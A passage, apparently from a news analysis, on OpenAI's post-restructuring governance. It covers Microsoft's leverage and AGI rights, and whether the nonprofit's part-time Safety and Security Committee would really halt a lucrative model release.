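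The restructuring did little to reduce the leverage that brought Altman back. OpenAI still needs its researchers and enormous computing power. Microsoft no longer has a cap on its returns, so it has more to lose if a dismissal goes badly. The directors can no longer threaten to cut Microsoft off by declaring that OpenAI has reached AGI, because Microsoft's rights now run until 2032 and cover AGI.

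The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee may be more useful than the power to fire anyone. Its four members can halt a model's release without removing the chief executive, and a whole staff is less likely to threaten to resign over a delayed product. The attorneys general have a right to meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times, so a committee under pressure could turn to them, an option the directors of 2023 apparently lacked. But Whitmer worried that the members might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. When he spoke, all four were part-time volunteers and the committee had no permanent staff.
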